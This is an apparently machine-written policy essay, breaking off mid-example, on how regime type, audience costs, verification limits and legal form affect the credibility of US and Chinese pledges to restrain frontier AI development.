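# Regime type and the credibility of international AI safety commitments

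## What makes a pledge to restrain AI credible

An international AI safety commitment is one government's promise to others to limit how it or companies on its territory build or use advanced artificial intelligence. Such promises resemble arms control treaties, in which rivals accept limits because each gains from the other's restraint. Most of the literature concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its usual example is an agreement between the United States, a democracy, and China, a party-state. In a party-state, one party controls office and policy, and its leading members can, at least in principle, remove the leader.

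A commitment is credible when others have reason to believe that keeping it will still be in the promiser's interest when the time comes. Even a sincere pledge may not last, because governments change and the reward for cheating may grow. Regime type, meaning how rulers gain, share and lose power, might matter because it affects who could expose a broken promise and who could punish the leader for it.

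### What governments could promise, and what outsiders could see

The most common proposal is a cap on training compute. Compute means the specialised chips needed to train and run AI models, and the calculations done on them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations per model, a ten-thousandfold spread. Compute is an attractive target because the chips are physical objects that come through a concentrated supply chain and can be counted by an inspector.

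Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, and most of the technical methods for it need years of further work. A state could also spread one large training run over many smaller sites of, say, 5,000 chips each. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore divide verification into confirming that declared computing is what its owner claims and confirming that no undeclared computing exists. Their methods are for computing that uses thousands of high-end chips for months. Checks that rely on sampling may be unable to distinguish a small violation from statistical noise.

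Even if a compute cap were perfectly complied with, much AI progress would remain unrestricted. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms keep improving models under a fixed compute limit, so a state could comply fully and still pull ahead.

A limit on AI systems that automate AI research would address part of that gap. Many decision makers already regard AI self-improvement as a red line, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), although researchers disagree about the risk and the timing. But compliance would be very hard to monitor. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations took less computing capacity than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia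 data-centre chip, and Scher considers a cluster that small effectively undetectable. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so serious research eventually needs a visible amount of compute. Inspectors could also interview the people able to advance the frontier, who probably number only in the tens of thousands. Interviews would become less useful as AI systems take over the research, because anyone can copy a system and hide the copies.

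A pledge to test models before release looks easier to verify because releases are usually public, but outsiders still need to know that the developer released the same model it tested and that the test measures something that matters. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science in which rewording prompts can change the results significantly, and note that the UK's AI Security Institute does not treat its own evaluations as certificates of safety. The pledge also doesn't cover systems that are never released to the public. Baker and colleagues mention cyberattack systems and unsafe internal research as uses that no inspection of public products would reveal.

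*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares commitments to keep military AI under human control with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, a ban that has no inspection system of its own. Military AI is probably even harder to verify, because software is intangible and its civilian and military applications are hard to tell apart. An inspector might see an officer at a console without learning whether that officer would make any decisions in a war. Inspection can also reveal too much. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on work by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because proving that an army lacks one weapon may show a rival which weapons it has. The paper concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. It argues that limits on developing superintelligence (systems far beyond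 human ability) have a better chance, because states could keep the relevant training clusters separate from their military computing.

Incident reporting is the easiest pledge to make. Baker and colleagues include a related rule among their candidates, disclosure of frontier models with their training compute and test results. An inspector could in principle recompute some of those figures, but accidents inside a laboratory are harder to verify. Foreign governments see only the accidents that are reported, so a year without reports is equally consistent with safety and concealment. Unless a whistleblower comes forward or someone abroad is harmed, there may be no check at all.

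### Why both sides can want restraint and still race

Suppose both governments believe that a joint pause would be better than a race. They may race anyway. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the situation as a game between two countries, each of which either pauses or advances. In his worked example the payoffs to a country are these:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
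| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. If the rival pauses, advancing yields 3.2 and pausing yields 2.5. If the rival advances, advancing yields 1.0 and pausing yields 0.6. Both countries therefore advance and get 1.0, although both would get 2.5 if they paused. This is the commitment problem in the form of a prisoners' dilemma. The numbers are illustrative (Gan says that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and on strategic control), but the argument depends only on their order.

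A pledge to restrain AI can fail even if neither government is aggressive. Baker and colleagues describe the fear that a state that takes care alone may weaken its own industry and still face the same hazards from other countries' systems. A government with that fear could fully intend to keep its word and still break it, because it cannot tell whether the other side is complying.

### When cheating pays

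A pledge can fail because nobody detects a breach in time, or because the violator doesn't fear what will happen once it is detected. Fred Iklé, later head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the negotiators of his day worried too much about detection and too little about what would follow it. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless he fears consequences that outweigh his gains. He considered four such consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further.

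Both failures fit into one inequality. It is a simplification, useful mainly for keeping the pieces apart. Breach pays when

**G > p × (F + D)**

where G is the gain from cheating, p the chance that others discover the breach in time to respond, F the cost of the foreign response and D the domestic penalty. Take invented numbers: G = 10, F = 12 and D = 8. The full penalty is 20, so deterrence requires p above 0.50. Now remove the domestic penalty. With D = 0 only the foreign response remains, and p must exceed 0.83. A leader who answers to nobody at home thus has to face much better inspectors to be equally trustworthy.

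The same arithmetic explains Iklé's pessimism about mild responses. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recounts his argument that merely restoring the earlier balance is a weak deterrent, because a cheat who is caught is no worse off than before. Iklé's phrase for the cheat's view was "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the inequality, a response that only takes back the gain means F = G = 10. With D = 0, no probability short of certainty will deter cheating. With the domestic penalty of 8 restored, the required probability falls to about 0.56. Domestic punishment therefore matters most when the foreign response is weak, which is common if Iklé was right about how injured countries behave. He thought that to respond more strongly, the injured country had to be ready to spend more on defence and risk sharper military competition.

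Gan is more optimistic, at least in his model, which includes no domestic penalty. In his example, a detection chance of about 32 percent is enough to deter cheating. Undetected cheating yields 3.2 and joint restraint 2.5, so the cheat gains 0.7. Discovery leads to an open race, which yields 1.0, so he loses 2.2, and 0.7 divided by 2.2 is 0.32. The loss is this large because the cheat also dislikes the race: 0.7 of it is the forfeited gain, and 1.5 is the value he placed on joint restraint. A leader who thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated would lose much less, so his case is closer to Iklé's. The same inspection scheme could therefore deter one leader but not his successor.

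The threat to resume racing must be believable. It is in Gan's example, where a country that discovers a breach gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by sitting still. If the race looked so dangerous that the injured government preferred to sit still, F would collapse, and the cheating government would know it. The threat must also be believable in the agreements without built-in enforcement that *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes, because the likely penalty for a violator includes the other parties ceasing to comply.

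The terms of the inequality are not independent, because proof that convinces foreign governments may also embarrass the leader at home. D can be negative if the public or the party admires a leader who outwits a rival. The term p covers only discovery early enough for a response to help. In Gan's model, growing stocks of compute shorten that period, so the same inspection effort deters less each year. Deterrence also falls well short of prevention, since at the 32 percent threshold a leader who breaks the pledge anyway succeeds about two times in three.

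### Which regimes, and where the type could matter

The usual classification of autocracies comes from the political scientist Barbara Geddes. In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) define a regime by the basic rules, formal and informal, that determine which group can supply leaders and who influences the choice of leader and policy. They count 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. Geddes's original 1999 scheme had three types. In a dominant-party regime (here called a party-state), the party governs. In a military regime, the armed forces govern as an institution. In a personalist regime, neither a strong party nor a unified military constrains the dictator, so no group can readily punish him. The scheme excluded monarchies and some rarer forms. Democracies, where voters can remove their rulers at elections, are the comparison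 group.

Treating all autocracies as one type would be a serious mistake. Iran has had no democratic interlude since 1925, yet Geddes and colleagues count two regimes there, the Shah's monarchy and the clerical state that replaced it in 1979, with different elites and very different foreign policies. An assessor also cannot tell an autocracy's type from its constitution. A military regime and a personalist one may have the same formal institutions and differ only in whether the officers around the leader can restrain him. A party-state can also drift toward personalist rule if its leader takes personal control of appointments and the security services, perhaps without changing any law.

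Regime type could affect every term of the inequality, most obviously D. Voters may punish a democratic leader for cheating, and senior party members may punish the head of a party-state, but a personalist ruler has left hardly anyone able to do so. Research on military crises finds that threats are less credible mainly when they come from personalist or unsettled regimes, while party-states do about as well as democracies. All this assumes that the domestic audience dislikes cheating.

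A democracy's free press, independent courts and protected whistleblowers should make a breach harder to hide. Baker and colleagues caution that the effectiveness of a whistleblower programme depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and a state that can threaten its engineers' families can more easily keep them quiet. But democracies can also keep large projects secret, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project, and a classified AI project would have similar secrecy.

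F depends on the regime type of both parties. How much a foreign response hurts the cheating leader depends partly on whether he or she can shift the harm onto the population. The strength of the response depends on the injured state, and if that state is a democracy, its government may need to persuade the public before it responds. Iklé thought the evidence had to strike the public as authoritative and impartial, a standard that secret intelligence often can't meet. The effect of regime type on G is the most speculative. The gain that matters is the decision-maker's own, and a ruler who would personally control a powerful AI system may value it more than a leader who must hand it over after an election. But an elected leader facing a close vote also has reasons to seek a short-term advantage.

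### The order of the tests, and two ways to be wrong

These terms suggest an order for judging a pledge. The assessor can start with how much a breach would damage the leader's position at home, then look at the legal form, which affects how easily a successor can walk away. The next step is to consider how long a secret breach could last, how open the state is, and how well each side knows the other's progress. If doubt remains, the assessor can ask what the government has already done that a government planning to cheat would have been unwilling to do, and whether it can bind the companies that train the models. Technical checks on compute come after that, because their value depends on what the earlier tests left uncovered. It is worth applying the whole set to the pledges Washington and Beijing made between 2024 and 2026 only after these steps.

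The assessor can err by trusting a cheat or by rejecting an honest partner. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, and evidence of illicit biological weapons work there emerged later. Accusations can also go further than the evidence supports. Roberts recalls two that failed to persuade sceptics: the Reagan administration's "Yellow Rain" charge that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and the Clinton administration's claim that a pharmaceutical plant it bombed in Sudan was making weapons. The Yellow Rain affair left many allies doubting America's handling of evidence in general. Requiring less evidence for an accusation catches more cheats but also leads to more accusations against honest parties.

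The two errors need not be equally harmful. Under Gan's payoffs, a government that pauses while its partner cheats gets 0.6 instead of the 1.0 it would have got by racing, a loss of 0.4. A government that races when its partner would have kept its word loses 1.5. With those payoffs, a government would be justified in taking a chance on a rather doubtful partner. But if falling behind meant permanent subordination, as some officials on both sides may well believe, it would want to be nearly certain of its partner before agreeing to anything.

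## What breaking the pledge would cost the leader at home

Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the domestic penalty a leader faces for breaking a public commitment. Almost everything they know about it comes from military crises, in which leaders threaten force and then either use it or back down. A pledge to restrain AI is a promise not to act, so the findings need some adapting before they can be applied to the term D in the inequality.

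### Fearon's argument

Every leader in a crisis wants to look determined, even one who is bluffing, so saying "we will fight" proves nothing. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition in which two leaders each decide at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down always loses whatever is at stake in the dispute. A leader who backs down after a public confrontation also incurs an audience cost, which grows as the confrontation goes on.

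Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader would lose 2 by conceding a dispute and 5 by going to war, so he would rather concede. After one public threat, backing down would add a loss of 1, for a total of 3, and he would still concede. After weeks of escalation, the added loss has grown to 4. He would now lose 6 by backing down, so he would rather fight, and a rival who understands this has a reason to give way. A leader who doesn't want a war will hesitate to escalate publicly, because he could reach the point where he prefers war to backing down. A rival can therefore learn something about a leader's willingness to fight from his public escalation. But escalation is also dangerous, because both leaders may reach that point before either learns that the other has.

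In *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, Slantchev (2012) lists five premises behind the audience cost argument. Backing down must harm the leader beyond the loss of the stakes, the harm must grow with escalation, and it must be able to grow until the leader prefers war to conceding. The leader must also have no other way to coerce the opponent, and the threat must not make conceding harder for the opponent. None of the five premises concerns regime type. Fearon proposed as a plausible working hypothesis that democracies generate larger audience costs, but many later writers treated this as part of the theory.

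An AI pledge can be credible with a smaller domestic penalty than Fearon's threats require. In Fearon's model, a leader carries out a threat only if he fears the domestic audience more than he fears a war. A leader tempted to break a compute cap must also consider how other countries would respond, so even a moderate domestic penalty could be enough to prevent a violation.

### Who can punish an autocrat

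In 2008 the political scientist Jessica Weeks challenged the assumption that only voters can impose audience costs. She argued that a domestic audience makes a leader's threat more credible under three conditions.

The people who could punish the leader must be able to coordinate to do it. Weeks compares their position to a stag hunt, a game in which each hunter wants to join only if enough others will. An official who moves against the leader alone may lose his job or his life. If the leader controls the secret police and appointments, officials can't safely find out what their colleagues think, and those who owe him their careers have little reason to want him gone. Nikita Khrushchev lacked that control. The men who removed him in 1964 first secured the cooperation of the Soviet secret police, the KGB. Nearly all top officials kept their posts afterwards. Argentina's junta removed three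 of its own leaders between 1976 and 1983. In North Korea, Kim Il Sung once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo, and he filled high offices with relatives.

The audience must also think that backing down after a threat is worse than never having made one. Weeks saw no reason why senior officials in an autocracy would care less than voters about their country's credibility or their leader's competence.

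Finally, foreigners must be able to see that the leader could be punished, though they don't need to know what the audience thinks of the policy. Western newspaper reports on Khrushchev's insecure hold on power, before and after the Cuban missile crisis, were enough to show that he could be. New regimes meet this condition poorly even if they hold elections, because nobody knows yet whether the official rules are the ones people follow.

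Weeks tested the argument on military disputes from 1946 to 1999. She looked at whether the target of a threat or use of force answered with military action of its own, on the reasoning that targets resist less often when they believe the threat. After controlling for relative power, alliances, geography and the issue in dispute, she estimated these probabilities:

| Regime making the threat | Probability that the target resists |
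|---|---|
| Stable democracy | about .27 |
| Party-state | about .27 |
| Military regime | .37 |
| New democracy | .44 |
| Personalist regime | .48 |

Of the four other regimes in the table, only the personalist one differs from stable democracies at the 95 percent confidence level in these predictions. Democracies have an advantage when all autocracies are grouped together, but it comes from the personalist and unsettled regimes in that group. The measure is indirect, however. A target might resist a personalist ruler because it doubts that he gains much from fighting, whatever his audience thinks.

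*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) estimates the penalty for each country without assuming anything about regime type. In its model, two countries choose each month between peace, crisis and war, and a country incurs a penalty if it de-escalates while its opponent carries on. The estimates are the penalties that best explain the recorded behaviour of 179 pairs of countries between 1993 and 2007. They have no natural unit, so only their relative sizes are meaningful.

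Democracies had larger penalties on average, but the groups overlap a good deal. Autocracies with no legal procedure for removing the leader averaged about 8, and those with such a procedure, including China and Vietnam, averaged 12. Among democracies and mixed regimes, countries with an international rival averaged 14. Those without a rival averaged 17 if they had a directly elected executive or a free press. The United States and Russia were both in the group averaging 14, so it is hard to conclude much from the two-point difference between their group and China's.

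Having rivals was more closely associated with a weak domestic penalty (a correlation of 0.32) than democracy was with a strong one (0.18). Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that voters give their leaders more freedom when facing an enemy. The United States and China are rivals, so an American president might have more room to break an AI agreement with Beijing than the usual view of democratic accountability implies.

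### What happens when a president backs down in a survey

Leaders who expect severe punishment for backing down avoid getting into that position, so the largest audience costs rarely appear in historical records. Experiments avoid this problem, but they rely on imaginary crises.

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) surveyed Americans about a scenario in which one country invades its neighbour. Some respondents read that the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that he threatened to intervene and then didn't. The United States stays out in both versions, so any difference in approval comes from the broken threat. Tomz also varied the invader's type of government, motive and power, the American interests at stake, and how far the president escalated before backing down.

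In Tomz's experiment, the broken threat lowered approval by 16 percentage points, according to *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015), which adapted the design. When Tomz asked respondents why they disapproved, 72 percent cited the president's saying one thing and doing another. The penalty grew with the level of escalation and was especially evident among politically active citizens, who have the most influence over policy.

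A sixteen-point drop is large, but the respondents had just read two contradictory statements side by side, so they were more aware of the contradiction than most citizens would be. In real life, months might pass between the statements, and the president would have an explanation ready.

### The critics, and Slantchev's reply

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, examined crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any in which audience costs mattered much. Leaders mostly avoid threats that would trap them. They warn of unspecified "grave consequences", and when they back down they can argue that the opponent's action wasn't what they had warned against, or that some minor gesture already carried out the threat. Publics also care more about a policy's substance than about consistency. Snyder and Borghard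 found no case in which a public that disliked the use of force punished a leader for not carrying out a threat to use it. A public that does punish weakness may do so whether or not the leader made a threat. And authoritarian opponents don't seem to reason about democratic audiences as the theory requires.

In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser argued that the standard dispute data contain few explicit threats and that the absence of a military response is a poor sign that a threat worked. When they used a dataset of explicit coercive threats, they found that threats from democracies were no more effective than those from other states. Their criticism of the measurement also applies to Weeks's figures, so the .27 for party-states is weaker evidence than its precision suggests.

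The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion from diplomatic history. According to Slantchev, Trachtenberg argues that democratic leaders avoid limiting their own options, and that when they do commit themselves publicly, their opponents take little notice.

Slantchev replies that the claim that leaders avoid public commitments conflicts with the claim that opponents ignore them. Opponents would be foolish to ignore commitments that tie a leader's hands, and leaders have no reason to avoid commitments that don't. He also thinks the evidence that opponents ignore them is thin. For the Eastern Crisis of 1878, for example, Trachtenberg relies on the Russian ambassador in London, Shuvalov, who advised his government not to let Britain's warlike public opinion provoke it. Shuvalov's superiors may not have agreed, and his career was ruined after Russia gave way. But Slantchev agrees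 that factors other than audience costs better explain many crises, and that theorists have struggled to explain why an audience acting in its own interest would punish a leader for backing down.

Slantchev's argument is logically stronger, but his critics' point about vagueness is more useful for assessing a pledge. If leaders avoid clear commitments because they are politically damaging to break, then the wording of a commitment shows how much a leader is prepared to risk. A president who promises to authorise no training run above 10²⁵ operations before a given date gives opponents a specific sentence to quote if the promise is broken, whereas a promise to "develop AI responsibly" is too vague to be used that way.

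The objection that voters care about policy rather than consistency matters less for a pledge than for a threat. In Fearon's account, the threat itself must create a new political penalty for backing down, because otherwise the rival would learn nothing from it. A foreign government judging an AI pledge only needs to know whether breaking it would hurt the leader politically. American voters who wanted AI restrained anyway could punish a president for abandoning restraint even if they had forgotten his promise. But that penalty would disappear if they changed their minds.

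### From broken threats to broken promises

Levy and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing a broken AI pledge. They gave 2,226 Americans, recruited online in the summer of 2014, a scenario like Tomz's, but in some versions the president promised to stay out of the war and then sent troops. Like an AI pledge, a promise to stay out is a promise not to do something.

| What the president did | Approval |
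|---|---|
| Promised to stay out, stayed out | 51% |
| Threatened force, stayed out | 29% |
| Threatened force, used it | 53% |
| Promised to stay out, used force | 41% |

The leader lost 22 points for breaking the threat and 12 for breaking the promise. One possible reason, which the researchers didn't test, is that a threat specifies the action that will trigger it, whereas people may hear a promise to stay out as applying only "at this time". If this explanation is right, breaking an AI pledge would hurt a leader more if the text stated how long the pledge lasts and what would release a party from it.

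Other respondents read that the president changed course because of new information that intervention was in the American interest, and that military experts agreed. Approval of the broken promise was then 51 percent, statistically indistinguishable from the 53 percent for a president who had threatened force and used it. The penalty had practically vanished. (For a president who backed out of a threat, the same kind of excuse did more than remove the penalty. His approval rose to 65 percent, 14 points above that of a president who had stayed out from the start.)

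This is a problem for AI agreements, because a government that resumes a forbidden training programme will almost certainly say that it has learned something new, most obviously that the other side is cheating or about to overtake it. The supporting intelligence will probably be secret, so voters could not check it, and the experiment gives little reason to think they would demand to. A believable excuse would reduce D to almost nothing and leave only the foreign response as a deterrent. The drafters could try to reduce the problem by requiring a party that claims new information to show it to an outside body before acting on it.

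Experiments on actual international agreements have had mixed results. Chaudoin (2014), in *Promises or Policies?*, pointed out that people care about a leader's policies as well as whether the leader keeps promises, and used a trade agreement to test the two against each other. News that their leader had broken the agreement mattered mainly to people without a firm view on trade restrictions, while those who already supported or opposed restrictions reacted weakly.

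The results on climate policy are more encouraging. In *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion*, Tingley (2019) reports survey experiments on the Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own non-binding emissions goals. Americans supported emissions controls much more in scenarios where their government had joined, so a pledge doesn't have to be legally binding to affect opinion. Tingley and Tomz ran related experiments for *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* and found that criticism from foreign countries also increased American support for honouring the agreement.

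That finding suggests that a domestic penalty for breaking an AI pledge could start with a foreign government detecting the breach and publicising it. But foreign accusations would carry less weight on AI than on climate, because the accuser would often be China, and many Americans would discount what Beijing said about their own government.

The older evidence about threats does apply directly to one part of an AI agreement, the injured party's warning that it will resume racing if it finds a breach, which is a threat in Fearon's sense. A president who had given this warning in public might find it awkward to back down, which would make the foreign response F more believable. But the president might also restart the race over a doubtful accusation to avoid that awkwardness.

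### Chinese audiences

China's leaders pay attention to public opinion, and survey experiments there have found something like audience costs. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe asked Chinese citizens about disputes in the East and South China Seas. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had first explicitly threatened to use force, but they approved of vague tough talk even when the government took no action. In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston studied how Beijing might retreat from a crisis over islands without angering the public. Some justifications reduced disapproval, including China's identity as a peaceful country and the economic cost of a war.

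A government that controls most of the news can choose which of these justifications people hear. More importantly, both studies concern territory, where the public punishes weakness towards a foreign country. Breaking a promise of restraint made to the United States might look like strength. For a nationalist audience D could then be close to zero or even negative, and nationalist anger in Beijing would be evidence against the pledge. (The same is true of American voters who think their country should never have agreed to slow down.)

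If ordinary citizens are an unreliable audience, the case for Chinese credibility depends on the party elite, as it does in Weeks's argument. But her data end in 1999, and Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's end in 2007. Xi Jinping became party leader in 2012, so neither dataset can show whether China still belongs with the party-states.

Weeks took her coding from Geddes, whose tests for a personalist regime include whether the leader controls the security apparatus and appointments. On both points China has moved towards personalist rule. In 2018 it abolished the two-term limit on the presidency and put the People's Armed Police under the sole command of the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. In 2022 he took a third term as party leader, named no successor and filled the top leadership with allies. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of that commission who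 had risen under Xi. Officials who saw this have good reason not to voice any doubts about Xi.

However, the Communist Party still has working organisations down to the village and decides who gets government jobs, which are two of Geddes's marks of a party-state. Xi doesn't rule through his relatives, as the Kims do. The Central Committee still formally elects the general secretary, and the party removed Hu Yaobang from that post in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989. But in both cases the decisive push came from Deng Xiaoping and other retired elders who outranked the general secretary, and Xi has no such elders above him.

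China abruptly ended its zero-Covid policy in December 2022, although Xi had identified himself closely with it. The government dropped most of the policy within weeks, after protests and with infections already spreading. That suggests the leadership does respond to pressure. But Xi suffered no visible political harm for the reversal, as he would have if there had been an audience cost.

Xi's colleagues may constrain him in private, but Weeks's third condition requires that Washington be able to see the constraint. On balance, an assessor should place China between the party-state and the personalist regime, and give a Chinese pledge less credit for elite punishment than the party-state average of .27 would support. Signs that would justify more credit include a designated successor, a senior official who disagrees in public and keeps his post, and a security service that answers to the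 Politburo collectively.

### Would American voters punish a breach?

Americans seem to favour restraint on AI. In a spring 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, while 9 percent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. The Pew Research Center found in June 2025 that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37 percent in 2021.

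A politician would notice these majorities, but Gallup's respondents were choosing between domestic safety rules and faster AI development. A president who broke an international pledge would tell voters that keeping a promise to China meant falling behind it. The estimates for countries with rivals and the experiment with new information both suggest that many voters would accept that argument.

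Disapproval of a breach also has to affect votes before it hurts a president. Voters weigh many issues, and someone who dislikes the breach may still prefer the president's party on taxes or immigration. A president in a second term can't run again, so lost votes would hurt his party and perhaps his chosen successor. Congress could impose other penalties, though its power to do so depends largely on the pledge's legal form.

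Voters might not notice the breach. Tomz and Levy et al. told their respondents exactly what the president had promised and what he then did. Voters would not automatically get that information if a company trained a model with three times the permitted compute in an existing data centre. They would need a leak, an official finding or a foreign accusation to learn of it, and then someone to explain why the number mattered. The opposition party has a motive to explain this, unless it also thinks the pledge was a mistake.

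If a leader breaks the pledge secretly, the domestic audience may be better informed in a party-state than in a democracy. Weeks argued that regime insiders would know when a leader had gone back on his word even without a free press. Senior officials in Beijing might well know about a hidden Chinese training programme, while American voters would never hear of a similar one in the United States. But some of those officials would have approved the programme, and the rest would have to decide whether a broken promise to Washington was worth a confrontation with Xi.

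### What an assessor should look for

The most useful evidence is a named group that could remove or defeat the leader and would want to do so over this particular pledge. The evidence is stronger if the group has punished a leader for a foreign policy failure before and its members kept their positions afterwards. The assessor should then ask how the group would learn of a breach, and whether the pledge is specific enough for its members to agree that one had occurred. If the leader could excuse a breach by citing secret intelligence that nobody outside the executive could examine, the assessor should discount the domestic penalty heavily. The assessor should also check when the next election or party congress is due, because a breach shortly after one gives people time to forget before the next.

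Public anger constrains a leader only if he expects it in advance and it outweighs what he would gain by breaking the pledge. In the earlier example, with a gain of 10 and a foreign response worth 12, a domestic penalty of 2 would lower the chance of detection needed to deter him only from 83 to 71 percent, so he might well cheat anyway.

Germany's experience in the Second Moroccan Crisis of 1911 shows that audience costs can exist without stopping a government from backing down. Its foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Waechter, stirred up nationalist feeling with threats against France, and the government then accepted a settlement that much of the public saw as a humiliation. Slantchev rightly cites the severe political damage the government suffered as evidence that audience costs exist.

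## Which legal form binds the next government

The penalties for breaking a pledge fall mostly on the leader who made it. A successor who campaigned against the pledge may gain votes by dropping it, so the domestic penalty D could be negative for him from the start. An AI agreement meant to last a decade will outlast at least one American presidency. Its drafters have to plan for a president who never wanted it, and they can try to do so through its legal form.

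### Who can make a promise and who can end it

The United States can make an international promise in four ways. A treaty, as the US Constitution uses the term, needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. Congress can instead approve an agreement by statute, which takes a simple majority in each house, although ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. A president can also conclude an executive agreement on his own authority, which still binds the country under international law. A political commitment has no legal force and usually needs no vote.

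China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress the power to ratify and abrogate treaties. The committee has about 170 members and meets roughly every two months. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve less important agreements itself. The leader can also simply make a statement.

| Form | Who must consent | Who can end it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
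| US treaty | President and two-thirds of senators voting | In practice, the president | After the notice period in the text, often six months |
| US agreement approved by statute | President and both houses | President probably, but only Congress can repeal the statute | Notice period for the agreement, a new law for the statute |
| US executive agreement | President | President | Notice period, if any |
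| US political commitment | President | President | At once |
| Chinese ratified treaty | Standing Committee | Standing Committee | Notice period, plus a committee session |
| Chinese leader's statement | Leader | Leader | At once |

The American constitution has rules for making a treaty but none for ending one. When members of Congress challenged Jimmy Carter's decision to end the defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who had the power to do so. Presidents have since acted as if they had it. Congress has tried to limit them, with little success. A 2019 law required the administration to give Congress 120 days' notice before withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights over Russia and the West, but the Trump administration left in 2020 without giving that notice. A later law forbids the president to leave NATO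 without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no president has tested it.

An American president may also have less choice of form than the table suggests. Under a 1961 law, a promise to limit the country's armaments in a militarily significant way needs either a treaty or an act of Congress. It is unclear whether a cap on civilian training runs would count as such a limit, and a president who wanted to avoid Congress would argue that it doesn't.

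China's formal rule for leaving a treaty is stricter than America's, because the same committee must approve entry and exit. But the committee's chairman sits in the party's top leadership and its members don't defy that leadership on foreign policy, so the committee isn't much of a veto player (a body whose consent is needed to change policy). Ratification still has some value, since it makes ministries review the text and gives officials something to cite, but it gives Washington little evidence about whether anyone could stop Xi Jinping from changing his mind.

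The Paris Agreement on climate change is a rare case in which the United States and China joined the same agreement by different routes. In September 2016, China's Standing Committee ratified it and Barack Obama accepted it on his own authority. The United States has since left, rejoined and left again, while China is still a member. China has had the same leader throughout and chose its own targets, so its continued membership should not be credited to the committee's ratification. Neither country has ratified the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear test explosions. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. China signed it in 1996, and the Standing Committee is not what has delayed ratification, because a Chinese leadership that wanted the treaty in force could have had the committee's approval within months.

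### Why a veto might strengthen a promise

The political scientist Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that legislatures make international promises more believable. Involving them makes a promise harder to give, because the government has to find terms that legislators will accept. The promise is then easier to keep, because legislators who helped to shape it are less likely to obstruct it when they have to approve the money and pass the laws. Foreigners can also judge from the debate how much support the promise has. Martin found that countries whose parliaments took an organised part in European Union bargaining, such as Denmark, were better at putting the agreed rules into national law.

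Martin also argued that presidents choose the treaty form when they most need to be believed, because the effort of winning two-thirds of the Senate shows that they are serious. She disputed the common view that they use executive agreements mainly to get around a hostile Senate. In a 2019 comparison of American agreements, Julian Nyarko found that treaties lasted longer than agreements approved by Congress in other ways, which is consistent with Martin's account. But presidents may save the treaty form for promises that would have lasted anyway.

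Martin's argument covers both the difficulty of joining a treaty and the difficulty of leaving it, which American law separates. Sixty-seven senators have to agree before the country can join, but the president can withdraw alone. The Senate vote therefore works mainly by screening out treaties that lack broad support. A treaty that passes probably has supporters in both parties, so the next president is less likely to want to leave. If he does, the vote gives senators no power to stop him, though they can make leaving more awkward by refusing to repeal the laws that carry out the treaty.

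### What a dove pays for a treaty

The filter is harder on some presidents than on others. People often say that only Richard Nixon, a fierce anti-communist, could have opened relations with China. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, argue that a dove could have done it too, but at a higher price. Their model gives each American politician the payoff

**U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + r)**

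where m is the share of national resources that the United States spends on its military, r is the share its rival spends, and g is how hawkish the politician is. The first part is what remains for spending at home. The second is the country's share of whatever the two sides are competing for, which matters more to hawks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that both countries spend 0.25 and a treaty would cut both to 0.15. A rival that cheats stays at 0.25.

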